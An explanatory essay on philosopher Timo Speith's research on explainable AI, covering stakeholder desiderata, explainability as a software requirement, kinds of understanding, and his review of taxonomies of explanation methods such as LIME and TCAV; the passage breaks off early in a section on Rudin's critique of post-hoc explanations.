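# Timo Speith on explainability requirements and taxonomies of explainable AI

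## Speith's work and the problem of opaque AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. In the early 1980s, computer scientists were already writing programs to explain the advice of expert systems, which followed rules written by people. Interest revived when systems that learn from data began to influence who gets a loan or a job interview, because even the engineers who build them often cannot tell why a system produced a particular output. Timo Speith, a philosopher and computer scientist, studies what people need in order to understand these systems and what that understanding is good for.

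Speith studied philosophy and computer science at Saarland University and completed a doctorate in philosophy there in 2023. The thesis, *Building Bridges for Better Machines*, connects explainability to machine ethics, the attempt to constrain machines to behave in morally acceptable ways. Speith is now a fixed-term lecturer at Bayreuth and, according to the University of Bayreuth's page *Dr. Timo Speith*, focuses on existing, "non-sci-fi" AI systems. From 2019, Speith was also part of the team of Explainable Intelligent Systems, a joint project of Saarland University, TU Dortmund and Bayreuth. Its computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists studied what society can reasonably want from AI and how explanations might help provide it. The Volkswagen Foundation paid about 1.86 million euros for the main phase, from May 2021 to May 2024.

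Some of Speith's papers treat explainability as a requirement that engineers can write into a specification and test for. A 2022 review, which he wrote alone, examines the schemes researchers use to classify explanation methods. Other papers concern trust, responsibility and human oversight. Apart from the review, he wrote much of this work with colleagues, often with someone else as first author.

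### Why a learned model is hard to explain

Suppose a bank turns down a loan application. If the bank scores applicants by a short list of rules, adding points for income and subtracting them for missed payments, the loan officer can read the reason from the score sheet. If the bank instead uses a neural network trained on its records of past loans, nobody writes the rules. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs fit the records well enough. The bank can print out every weight and redo the arithmetic that led to the refusal, but no single weight stands for "income too low". How much income matters depends on the applicant's debts, age and all the other inputs, and that dependence is spread across the whole network. XAI researchers call such a model opaque because it is too complex for people to follow, even when they can inspect all its parameters.

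Opacity matters more because models don't reliably learn what their builders intended. In *Let's Talk AI*, Steffen, Lee and Steffen (2025) retell the case of a system for telling men from women that kept classifying Black women as men. Its developers eventually found that it was relying on makeup, which the Black women in the training data wore less often. The story comes from a podcast, so the details may be unreliable, but classifiers often rely on inputs that have nothing to do with the task. A lending model could rely on postcodes in the same way, and neither the bank nor the applicant would notice.

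An explainability method is a technique that produces information meant to explain a model or one of its outputs. The bank could avoid the problem by taking the ante-hoc route, which means building a model that people can follow from the start, such as a small decision tree. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), including Speith, see two drawbacks to this approach. The simpler model may predict less well, and even a decision tree is readable only to people with a certain expertise, while a very large one is readable to nobody.

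Alternatively, the bank keeps its network and tries to explain it after training, which makes the method post-hoc. It might resubmit the refused application with a slightly higher income, then with slightly lower debts, and see when the refusal becomes an approval. Researchers call such methods model-agnostic because they need no access to a model's internals and so would work on any kind of model. Model-specific methods use a particular model's internal structure. They work on fewer models, but Langer and colleagues describe them as generally more efficient and accurate, and as giving finer detail about individual cases.

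Methods also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single output, here the one refusal. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all applicants, and researchers usually produce it by fitting and examining a surrogate model, a simpler model that approximates the opaque one. A local explanation may not reflect how the model typically behaves, while a global one tends to be complicated and to require more background knowledge. These terms can be combined. For example, altering one application and observing the result is a post-hoc, model-agnostic and local method.

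### From explanation to what people want

The bank cannot tell from any of this which method to choose. Langer and colleagues complain that much XAI research had produced new methods without any check on whether they helped anyone, except perhaps developers. They start instead from a system's stakeholders, the people who have an interest in it, and from what those people want. They call these wants "desiderata", a term that covers interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands. Eight people wrote the paper, and Langer, Oster and Speith share first authorship.

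Their model is a chain:

1. An explainability method provides explanatory information.
2. A stakeholder engages with the information and comes to understand the system better.
3. The better understanding affects how far the stakeholder's desiderata are satisfied.

Circumstances can strengthen or weaken the second and third steps. A loan officer with customers waiting will get less from a detailed explanation than one with an hour to spare, and a mortgage decision calls for deeper understanding than a film recommendation.

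Other researchers had listed understanding as one of many benefits of explanations. Langer and colleagues argue that explanations produce the other benefits only by improving people's understanding, so a method that leaves people understanding no more than before has failed. This gives experimenters a reason to measure understanding, which they can do by asking people to predict what the model would decide for a given applicant, say which pieces of information it relies on, or draw how they think it works.

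They also distinguish two ways of satisfying a desideratum. Fairness, for example, is *substantially* satisfied if the lending model is fair, and *epistemically* satisfied if the stakeholder is in a position to tell whether it is. Explanations can always contribute to epistemic satisfaction, but they often do nothing directly for substantial satisfaction. An explanation may reveal that a model marks down applicants from one district, but the model will keep doing so until somebody changes it. The distinction is probably the most useful one in the paper, because it limits what anyone should promise that XAI will achieve.

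It also gives the bank a way to find out what went wrong. Suppose the bank has installed an explainability method and people still complain about unfair decisions. Working backwards, the bank first checks whether its loan officers can now tell fair recommendations from unfair ones. If they can, explanations can do no more and the lending model itself needs repair. If they cannot, the fault lies in an earlier step. The information may be of the wrong kind or in a format that loan officers do not understand, or the method may be unable to produce the right information, in which case the bank needs another one.

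The chain is a proposal about how the concepts are related, and in 2021 there was little evidence for its individual links. The authors drew 29 desiderata from more than 100 publications, but most of those publications asserted without testing that XAI would help with the desideratum in question. Where a publication did not say which stakeholders held a desideratum, the authors chose the stakeholders themselves, mostly by common sense. More information also does not always help. In one study they cite on automated personnel selection, additional information made the procedure seem more transparent to participants but less acceptable.

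### Five stakeholders and one refused loan

Langer and colleagues distinguish five classes of stakeholders, following earlier work by Arrieta and others, and pick out two typical desiderata for each. Applied to the bank, the scheme looks like this:

| Class | In the loan case | Typical desiderata |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The loan officer who works with the model's recommendations | Usability; appropriate trust |
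| Developers | The engineers who build and improve the model | Checking that it works as intended; performance |
| Affected parties | The applicant | Fairness; morally acceptable decisions |
| Deployers | The managers who decided to use the model | Acceptance; compliance with the law |
| Regulators | Those who set the legal and ethical rules for such models | Trustworthiness; accountability |

The classes overlap, since a loan officer may also apply for a loan. They are also coarse, because novice and expert developers need different things. The authors warn that the list comes mainly from computer science and may leave somebody out.

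The refused applicant cares about one decision. Langer and colleagues expect affected parties to ask mostly whether they themselves were treated fairly, which suggests a local explanation. From it, the applicant might learn that the model would have recommended approval if their existing debts had been a certain amount lower. The refusal makes the explanation matter more, because people ask for reasons mainly when an outcome goes against them, and an approved applicant may never ask. Langer and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanatory information changed how fair people thought a result was only when the result had violated their expectations.

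That sentence about debts would be of little use to a developer who suspects a fault in the model. The developer needs to know whether the network relies on something irrelevant, or whether the training data includes very few borrowers from some group. The developer can also work with technical output that would mean nothing to the applicant.

A regulator has to judge how the model behaves over thousands of applications, and local explanations can mislead here. Each refusal might come with a plausible reason while the refusals as a whole fall far more heavily on one group. Langer and colleagues therefore connect regulators with global explanations. They add that a regulator may never interact with the system. An engineer may run the explainability methods and explain the results to the regulator, so the engineer has to understand the model first. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of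 AI* (2025), regulators and auditors may also require rigorous documentation that conflicts with the simplicity end users look for.

Serving one stakeholder can also harm another. If applicants learn exactly what leads the bank's model to approve an application, some will tailor theirs to suit it, and the model's predictions will get worse. Langer and colleagues make this point about hiring tests. They also hold that some desiderata may turn out to have no moral or legal justification. Their conceptual model leaves such conflicts to case-by-case judgement, with ethicists and lawyers involved.

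Other researchers have since applied the scheme. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses the five classes, together with the categories from Speith's 2022 review, to choose explainability methods for a decision support system that must comply with the EU's AI Act.

### Speith on the future of AI

In *Let's Talk AI with Timo Speith* (2025), an interview with Barbara Steffen, Speith says a core thesis of the research is that different stakeholders need different explanations, before discussing AI in general. The interview took place at AISoLA, an interdisciplinary conference on AI, almost certainly at the meeting in Crete on 23–28 October 2023, *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality*. Speith refers to the AI Act as "forthcoming", which fits that date, and the editors were already writing their overview of the finished interviews in August 2024. Some of the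 wording may be somewhat later, because interviewees could edit their transcripts, according to the volume's *Preface* (2025).

Steffen asked Speith how capable AI would become, on a scale from one (systems like the ChatGPT of that time) to ten (artificial general intelligence that surpasses human capabilities). Speith, "somewhat of a tech optimist", answered eight or nine. He gave no date, so his answer is better read as a view of what the technology can reach than as a forecast. He thought that AI had already arrived in some respects, such as cancer diagnosis. Others at the conference were divided. In a survey by Steffen and colleagues with a little over 40 responses, half thought it likely that autonomous systems would surpass human capabilities, while 31% disagreed. In the three years since the interview, AI has gone from chatbots to agents that often finish a skilled programmer's day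 of work. OpenAI (October 2026) also published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Speith's answer therefore looks much less daring than it did at the time.

Speith was sceptical about superintelligence, but described the term as often meaning a *conscious* system whose intelligence far exceeds that of humans. Writers more commonly use it for ability alone. Someone could doubt that machines will ever be conscious and still expect them to outthink people at everything, so it is unclear what Speith thinks of superintelligence in this second sense.

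Speith's optimism extends to AI's effect on society, but it rests more on researchers and lawmakers than on the technology. Speith compared AI to a hammer, which can be used to drive in a nail or commit a crime, but conceded that the comparison breaks down because AI can perpetuate historical biases without anyone intending it. Speith trusted the research community and European legislation to address such harms, especially the AI Act, which sorts systems by risk and sets obligations for each level. Speith liked that its drafters had tried to make it broad enough to cover kinds of AI that did not yet exist. Ethics is a separate question from law, however, and Speith doubted that anyone could draw up a general list of criteria for ethical AI. A bad song recommendation is a minor annoyance, but fairness and accuracy are crucial in a high-stakes decision, so each use may need its own assessment.

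In an interview, Speith wanted "AI designed for society, and perhaps even by society", rather than the AI of big technology companies, possibly through citizen science and community work. Moshe Vardi, another interviewee, wanted to slow those companies down, but Speith saw no clear need to. Speith argued that competition between the companies also puts pressure on governments, and may bring more money for public research and faster progress on legislation. That is possible, but the hope for AI built by society then depends on governments keeping up with the companies, and the interview includes no explanation of how they would.

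## Explainability as a software requirement

Suppose the bank's managers write in the lending model's specification that "the system must be explainable". The engineers can't build from that requirement because they don't know whether to explain the model to applicants or to auditors, or whether to explain one refusal or how the model treats debts in general. Testers can't test for it either until they know what counts as an explanation, since almost every system would pass if a page of documentation were enough, and none would if every applicant had to be able to follow the whole network.

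Köhl, Baum, Speith and three colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, observed that it is often unclear what people mean when they demand explainability. They proposed treating it as a non-functional requirement, which concerns a quality of the system, such as security or usability, rather than a particular function. That meant working out how engineers can learn what explanations people need, write those needs down precisely and check the finished system against them. The long-term aim was a standard procedure for certifying that a system is explainable.

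### Explainable to whom, and about what

Two of the six, Bohlender and Köhl, had done the groundwork without Speith in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019). By their definition, a representation of some information explains a thing to a target group if any representative member of the group who takes it in comes to understand that thing. In their example, a car's navigation system puzzles the driver by leaving the motorway and rejoining it at the next junction, because it has received a message about an accident. An engineer could find the reason in the log of traffic messages. The average driver could not, but would probably understand a symbol on the map. The log and the symbol contain the same information about the accident, but only the symbol explains the route to the driver. Because the definition only considers representative members of the group, a symbol that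 works for everyone else still counts as an explanation even if one driver cannot read maps.

Köhl and colleagues turned this into a template for requirements. Each requirement must specify the system, the target group, what is to be explained, the relevant aspect of it and the context. Bohlender and Köhl had already suggested adding contexts, since people may understand a complicated matter only if they have enough time. The bank could now require its lending system to be explainable to refused applicants, when they read the refusal letter, with respect to how their debts affected the decision. The same system might meet that requirement but fail one that it be explainable to auditors.

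Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, objected that the earlier account left open what exactly is to be explained. The objection is a little harsh, because the template has a slot for it, but they did collect candidates for that slot from the literature, including the system as a whole, its reasoning, its internal parameters, its intentions, a single decision and its accuracy. They define a system S as explainable to an addressee A, with respect to an aspect X and in a context C, exactly when there is an explainer E whose information I enables A to understand X in C.

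The same three authors work through a hospital example in a longer version of the paper, *Explainable software systems* (2022):

| Variable | Role | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| S | System | A medical diagnosis system |
| X | Aspect to explain | The findings |
| A | Addressee | The physician or the patient |
| C | Context | A medical examination |
| E | Explainer | The system itself, or the physician |
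| I | Information | What the explainer tells the addressee about the findings |

The system displays its findings on a dashboard. The physician understands them, so the system is explainable to the physician. The patient lacks the medical knowledge to interpret the dashboard without the physician's help. Whether the system is also explainable to the patient depends on who may serve as E. The definition alone allows the physician to do so, which makes the system explainable to the patient. Chazette and colleagues conclude that it is not, because they consider only systems that explain themselves directly to the end user. To be explainable to the patient in that sense, the system would have to present the results without medical jargon, clearly enough for a layperson to follow without help.

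So a hospital that buys such a system should also specify who or what must provide the explanations. Otherwise, a vendor could meet the requirement by hiring people to answer questions by phone instead of building a system that explains itself.

Once the hospital has filled every slot, a tester has something to check. The following requirement is an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

> When a physician opens a finding during an examination, the diagnosis system shall show the three measurements that contributed most to it. In a trial, 20 physicians who have never used the system each predict whether the finding would change for ten altered patient records, taking no more than a minute per record. The system passes if at least 16 of them are correct on eight out of ten records.

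The hospital and the vendor may negotiate the thresholds, but the engineers know what to build and the tester can report that the system fails.

These definitions aren't specific to AI, or even to software. Bohlender and Köhl meant theirs to cover systems that include hardware, so engineers could write a requirement for explainable hardware in the same form.

### What explanations improve and what they damage

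Chazette and colleagues based their definition on 229 papers, mainly from computer science, philosophy and psychology. They found 104 by searching selected journals and proceedings by hand and another 125 by following citations. They then held two four-hour workshops. In one, six philosophers and psychologists compared definitions from the literature with ones they had written beforehand. In the other, seven software engineers judged which qualities of a system explanations would improve or damage, at first without seeing the effects reported in the literature. The engineers later accepted every reported effect that they had not thought of themselves. Their agreement is weaker support than if they had thought of these effects independently, because it is easy to agree with an effect once somebody has pointed it out.

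The result is a catalogue of 57 quality aspects that explanations may affect, several of them in both directions. Explanations can make a system easier to use, but they can also clutter the interface and overwhelm people with information. They can reduce user efficiency because they take time to read, or improve it by helping users reach a judgement sooner. Users who understand a recommendation may decide more accurately, but an explanation may also lead them to accept a wrong one. Engineers can use explanations to find and remove data correlated with sensitive information that a model uses, though an explanation may itself disclose something private. Developers can maintain a system more easily if they can see its logic, but they also have to maintain the part that produces the explanations.

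Explainability was found to have only harmful effects on some software qualities. A bank that adapts its software to new lending rules may also have to adapt the explanations, and an explanation component adds to development costs from the start.

The catalogue records the direction of each effect, with an example from the literature, but not its size, so the bank cannot use it to work out whether explanations will save its loan officers time on balance. It is more convincing as a checklist, one of the uses suggested in the paper, because engineers who go through it will at least ask that question before they build anything.

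Its age is a larger problem. The literature search ended in March 2020, and the authors did not update it for the 2022 article. They acknowledge this but reply that similar concepts kept recurring in the 36 years of literature they covered. The definition may well still hold for that reason, but the catalogue is more likely to be outdated, because the search ended before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use. These chatbots can produce a fluent explanation of almost anything, which probably changes both the cost of explanations and the risk that people believe bad ones.

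The 2022 article also adds a reference model, a guide to what engineers should consider during analysis, design and evaluation. Its running example is a maker of self-driving cars that wants passengers to understand the car's choice of route:

- During analysis, the engineers decide which qualities the explanations should improve, here understandability and user experience, and what constrains them. Before the trip, passengers have time to compare routes. On the road, an explanation has to arrive early enough for them to choose another exit.
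- During design, they decide how to produce and present the explanations, using categories from Speith's taxonomy of explanation methods. The car relies on a neural network, so they add a post-hoc module, and they choose speech and icons over long texts.
- For evaluation, they measure how long passengers take to act on an explanation, and run a user study to see whether the passengers' picture of the system matches what it really does.

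The paper also separates evaluating the explanations from evaluating what they do for the system. Passengers might find every explanation clear and timely and still not enjoy the ride any more than before. This distinction is useful for anyone choosing a measure, but the car example is hypothetical, and the paper says the model still needs validation in practice.

### What it means to understand a system

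How testable the definition is depends on how well researchers can measure understanding. Chazette and colleagues count it as an advantage that they can do so with questionnaires or usability tests. However, one questionnaire item they quote has people report whether they understand, from the explanation, how the software works. This measures whether people feel that they understand, which Bohlender and Köhl had insisted is not enough. Psychologists have found that people systematically overestimate how well they understand everyday objects, and there is little reason to expect them to judge their understanding of neural networks more accurately.

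Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, suggest looking at what people can do instead. They sort the relevant abilities into six clusters and illustrate them with an AI system that ranks job applicants, one of whom is called April. The table adds how researchers have tested each ability:

| Ability | What it consists of | In the hiring case | Test |
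|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Grasping what a piece of information stands for | The hiring manager sees that April is in tenth place | Most studies take it for granted |
| Assessing | Judging whether an output, or something else about the system, is inadequate | April judges whether a protected attribute influenced her rejection | Choosing between equally accurate classifiers that work in different ways |
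| Predicting | Anticipating what the system will do | A job consultant foresees that the system will rank April highly | Predicting how a model will classify new cases |
| Intervening | Acting on the system to reach a goal | April adds influential information to her application | Finding which values to change in a decision tree to get another result |
| Explaining | Giving the causes of an output, or describing how the parts work together | Someone describes how the nodes of a decision tree produce the ranking | Finding the source of a classifier's failure |
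| Designing | Specifying the parts of a system that meets given demands | A developer constructs a fair and accurate system from meaningful features | No experiments known to the authors |

The abilities run roughly from the least to the most demanding, with intervening and explaining on the same level, but people can have a more demanding one without a less demanding one. Somebody who knows the software but not the job may be able to explain a ranking without knowing whether it is any good. Speith and colleagues warn against always aiming for the most demanding ability, because the right one depends on what the stakeholder wants to achieve. April only has to assess her own rejection, but an auditor who checks the whole system for fairness also has to predict that it will keep meeting the chosen standard.

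This exposes a fault in the sample requirement for the hospital. The requirement tests whether physicians can predict the system's findings, which they could do perfectly even if the system were often wrong. If the hospital wants physicians to catch mistakes, they need to be good at assessing whether a finding is correct. A better trial would mix correct and incorrect findings and count how often physicians accept the correct ones and reject the others.

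Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team first tried to explain what patterns the model had found, but could not give the clinicians satisfactory explanations. A simple graph of the predictions worked better, because the clinicians could compare it with their own assessment of the child. The study involved three clinicians and nine infants, too few to tell whether the graph would improve diagnoses, but it suggests that the model's inner workings, the obvious candidate for X, may be the wrong one. A definition can remind engineers to ask what the addressee needs to understand, but they still have to find the answer themselves, as this team did by building prototypes and watching clinicians use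 them.

### Quality or function?

Habiba, Bogner and Wagner's vision paper *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement* (2024) combines legal, end-user and engineering perspectives, and classifies explainability as an essential *functional* requirement rather than, as is usual, a non-functional one. This view has some merit. A functional requirement specifies something a system must do, such as giving an applicant the reasons for a refusal. A team can also assign a function to a developer and set a deadline for it, whereas a general quality is easy to postpone.

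One reply, which Sporsem and colleagues repeat from earlier work, is that explainability constrains how developers build a system and does not specify a function. This isn't very persuasive on its own, because a module that produces explanations has a function. A better reply draws on Chazette and colleagues' description of how engineers refine requirements. A demand for more security becomes a demand for a more secure login, and then for two-factor authentication. Two-factor authentication leads to functional requirements, but security is still a quality. In the same way, the demand that a diagnosis system be explainable to physicians leads to a panel with three measurements.

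Engineers also need a requirement for the quality, because they can deliver the function without it. The panel might appear on every screen as specified and still baffle every physician, and testers who check only the function would pass the system. The dispute therefore seems to be mostly about which stage of the work "explainability" should name. Software engineers still commonly call explainability a non-functional requirement. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) does so, and also draws on Chazette and colleagues' finding that explanations can make software easier to learn but may harm its performance and security.

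### Writing better requirements

Language models can now draft explainability requirements. *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025) uses them to turn user reviews into requirements. Participants generally preferred requirements that people had written, especially for their relevance and correctness.

Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, left people in charge and gave them a guideline with ten properties of a good explainability requirement. For example, a requirement should be verifiable, and it should be complete, stating the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome. Practitioners had rated correctness highly, but the researchers left it off the list because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a requirement captures what a stakeholder needs.

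They also built the guideline into a tool that uses a language model to draft and check requirements. Six practitioners averaged 1 minute 25 seconds per requirement with the tool and 1 minute 51 seconds without it. All six worked without the tool first, so practice may account for part of the difference. Eighteen software developers then rated the requirements, and their ratings showed no significant difference in quality between the two sets. One of the worst requirements written with the tool was nearly as vague as the bank's original sentence, although the guideline was meant to prevent such vagueness. It required explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand, but did not specify which parts of the interface were hard to understand, when the explanations should appear or how anyone could check that they had worked.

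Others are revising the definition itself. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compare several versions, including those of Köhl and colleagues and of Chazette and colleagues, and distinguish the system that explains from the system it explains. In their example, Bob tries to order coffee from a smart machine and gives up when he gets none. Later, an app on his phone tells him that the machine was still being cleaned. Bob uses the machine and the app at different times and in different places, so the definition gives each system its own context. A system that explains itself is self-explainable. The new definition also includes the goal of the explanation, such as trust or customer satisfaction.

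Leue and colleagues define "understand" using the six clusters of abilities, but their standard is very low because people need only one or several of the abilities to meet it. Recognizing would then be enough, so a hiring manager who can read the ranking would already understand it. A requirement has to specify which ability people need, or a tester can choose the easiest.

In the final version of their definition, Leue and colleagues require an explanation to consist of provably correct information and contribute measurably to understanding. The first requirement is their boldest change. Bohlender and Köhl had already held that information cannot be false, although a representation of it can mislead. Leue and colleagues go further by requiring that engineers be able to deduce the explanation from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. They concede that this is a problem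 for the surroundings, because any model of them idealises.

The new definition is also a problem for neural networks. A surrogate model only approximates the network, so what people learn from it may be useful without being provably correct. Under the new definition it would not count as an explanation, and neither would much of what XAI produces. Leue and colleagues themselves say that explanations do not strictly need to be correct and that false ones are merely undesirable. That is a good reason to keep correctness on their list of requirements and leave it out of the definition.

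## How explanation methods are classified

Even with a precise requirement, the bank's engineers have to choose an explainability method. Researchers publish hundreds of XAI papers a year, so a newcomer will probably start with a taxonomy, a scheme that sorts methods into groups. But there are now many taxonomies too. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. Speith chose them as representative and did not search systematically. One of them is the stakeholder paper he wrote with Langer and colleagues.

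The papers shared little beyond the distinctions between ante-hoc and post-hoc, model-agnostic and model-specific, and local and global methods. Speith found four ways of building a taxonomy.

### Four ways to sort methods

Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, mostly sort methods by functioning, meaning how a method extracts information from a model. Some methods change an input slightly and observe how the output changes. Others use the model's internal structure. One of these is DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) present in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. It compares a network's response to an input with its response to a neutral reference input, then passes the difference backwards through the network to work out how much each feature of the input contributed. Meta-explanations combine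 explanations from other methods. In one case Samek and Müller describe, researchers sorted heat maps from an image classifier into four clusters and found that in two of them the classifier was recognizing horses by a copyright tag on the photo. Speith recommends sorting by functioning to people who want to develop new methods.

Another approach sorts methods by their result, which may be feature importance, a surrogate model or examples. McDermid and colleagues mostly do this, and they classify counterfactual explanations as examples. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They state how an input would have to differ, ideally as little as possible, for the decision to change. For instance, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered the loan if the income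 had been £45,000. Sorting by result suits people choosing a method for an application, since they usually know what kind of explanation its users need.

Five papers take what Speith calls the conceptual approach and describe each method along several dimensions, above all stage (ante-hoc or post-hoc), applicability (model-agnostic or model-specific) and scope (local or global). TCAV, or Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, is post-hoc, model-specific and global. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use it to measure how much a concept such as stripes matters to a network that recognizes zebras:

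1. They collect photos of striped things and a set of random photos.
2. They find the direction in the network's internal activations that separates the two sets.
3. They count the share of zebra photos for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra".

Even a meaningless set of photos yields some direction, so they typically repeat the procedure 500 times with new random photos and reject concepts whose scores are inconsistent. Speith recommends the conceptual approach for a solid overview of the field, especially in interdisciplinary work. The approach is easy to extend, and Vilone and Longo add the output format. It may be too easy to extend, since Sokol and Flach list more than 30 dimensions, which is too many for an overview.

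The remaining four papers, including those by Arrieta and colleagues, Angelov and colleagues, and Belle and Papantonis, mix these approaches. They first divide methods by stage and applicability, then sort the post-hoc ones into explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Speith considers them best for newcomers, partly because they cover so many methods.

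One of the best-known methods in these taxonomies is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain a refused loan, LIME would create many altered copies of the application, get the network's prediction for each and fit a simple linear model to the predictions. Copies closer to the original count for more. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g matches the network f near the application, π defines what counts as near, and Ω is the complexity of g. The weights in g then indicate which features mattered most.

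Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

### One method, several labels

Speith collected the labels that different taxonomies give to the same methods. Five of the methods show the problem well:

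| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance (perturbation-based) | Surrogates |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation-based) | Leveraging structure |
| Integrated Gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (gradient-based) | Local perturbations |
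| Counterfactual explanations | – | Local explanation | Example-based | – |
| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation |

LIME is classified as a simplification, surrogate or feature-importance method. "Simplification" is another name for building a surrogate model, though a newcomer could easily take it to mean simplifying the original network. The other two labels are both correct, because LIME builds a surrogate and reads the importance of features from it.

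DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are harder to classify. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan developed Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) because a gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the input, can miss important features. Suppose a network's score rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. For an applicant with a value of 2, the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, here 0, to the applicant's value, and multiplies the average by the distance. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 credits the feature with the full rise of 1. DeepLIFT gets the same answer in one step from 0 to 2.

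McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients gradient-based. Samek and Müller reverse this, placing Integrated Gradients under perturbations. Speith reports the reversal without explaining it, but Samek and Müller probably use "perturbation" in a different sense. They count using gradients as a way to test a model's response to local perturbations, which is reasonable, since a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change. Speith took the category from them but gives gradients as an example of leveraging structure, so Integrated Gradients would belong under that heading in his version. The "perturbation-based" label for DeepLIFT is harder to defend, because Shrikumar and colleagues explicitly contrast DeepLIFT with perturbation methods.

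The taxonomies do not agree at all on how to classify counterfactual explanations and TCAV, and the inventors' own descriptions do not resolve the disagreement. Wachter and colleagues thought their proposal for counterfactual explanations fell outside all earlier taxonomies, and Kim and colleagues call TCAV a "global perturbation method".

Mixed taxonomies also present simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation as if a method could belong to only one of them, yet LIME plausibly belongs to all four. Two of the papers leave no room for visual or local explanations among model-specific methods, although gradient-based methods often explain a single output with a heat map. Speith calls such schemes "highly misleading", which is hard to reconcile with recommending them to newcomers, who are the least likely to notice these faults.

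### Speith's own taxonomy

Speith starts from the conceptual approach and adds functioning, result and output format as further dimensions. The table applies this scheme to LIME. Speith specifies only LIME's result. The output format comes from Vilone and Longo, and the other entries follow from how LIME works.

| Dimension | Categories | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Ante-hoc; post-hoc | Post-hoc |
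| Applicability (post-hoc methods only) | Model-agnostic; model-specific | Model-agnostic |
| Scope | Local; global | Local |
| Functioning | Perturbations; structure leveraging; architecture modification; meta-explanation | Perturbations |
| Result | Surrogate models; feature relevance; examples | Surrogate model and feature relevance |
| Output format | Numerical; rules; textual; visual; mixed; arguments; model | Mixed |
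| Other | Problem type; input data | Classification or regression; text, images or tables |

A method can have several entries in one dimension, so listing LIME as a surrogate method doesn't rule out other entries for it. "Arguments" present the features that counted for and against a decision. "Model" covers methods that produce another model, which engineers may then examine with a different method.

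Speith also proposes a database and a decision tree, though the review contains neither. Anyone could search and sort the database by the taxonomy's dimensions, for instance to find every method that displays feature relevance visually. The decision tree would lead people to a method through a series of questions, perhaps starting with whether the system already exists. There could be separate trees for high-stakes uses and for researchers from outside computer science.

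Whoever compiles the database will have to decide what counts as an explainability method. *Position* (2026) describes a survey, conducted with the help of a language model, of papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Explainability has no formal definition, so the survey could identify relevant papers only by whether they claimed to study it.

One could object that Speith adds another taxonomy to a field that already had too many. He concedes that another taxonomy will not solve every problem, which is why he proposes the other two tools. He also observes that a taxonomy becomes more useful as researchers classify more methods in it, but he places only a few in his own.

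The new scheme also fails to separate some difficult cases. Counterfactual explanations and TCAV both fall under feature relevance, although counterfactual explanations concern the values in an application and TCAV concerns a concept defined by the user. Speith suggests adding subcategories for the kind of feature. The problem is fairly small, because the two methods already differ in scope.

A bigger weakness is that Speith mentions fidelity, or how accurately an explanation represents what happens in the model, only as a possible extra dimension. The bank needs to know whether the reasons it gives applicants are the real ones. Fidelity is also hard to record in a taxonomy because it varies from case to case. LIME may approximate the network well near one application and badly near another, where the network's behaviour is less linear. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating fidelity for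 each explanation and showing users the estimate, which would probably help the bank more than a single rating for LIME.

Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, searched the literature systematically, merged the terms of more than 50 surveys into one taxonomy and used it to classify more than 50 methods. Their table of methods is much closer to the database Speith wanted, although readers cannot search and sort it as freely. They aimed for completeness, whereas Speith thinks the field is too broad for any single taxonomy to be useful and kept his short. An engineer comparing many methods will get more from Schwalbe and Finzel, but someone new to the field can learn Speith's seven rows in a few minutes. Neither taxonomy determines what a particular applicant needs to understand, and Schwalbe and Finzel explicitly leave that analysis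 to others.

### Must an understandable model be less accurate?

Most of these methods are necessary only if the bank uses an opaque model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that engineers should instead build ante-hoc models for decisions like parole or medical treatment. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because it would then be the same model, making the original unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the bank's network on 90% of applications is wrong about the other 10%.

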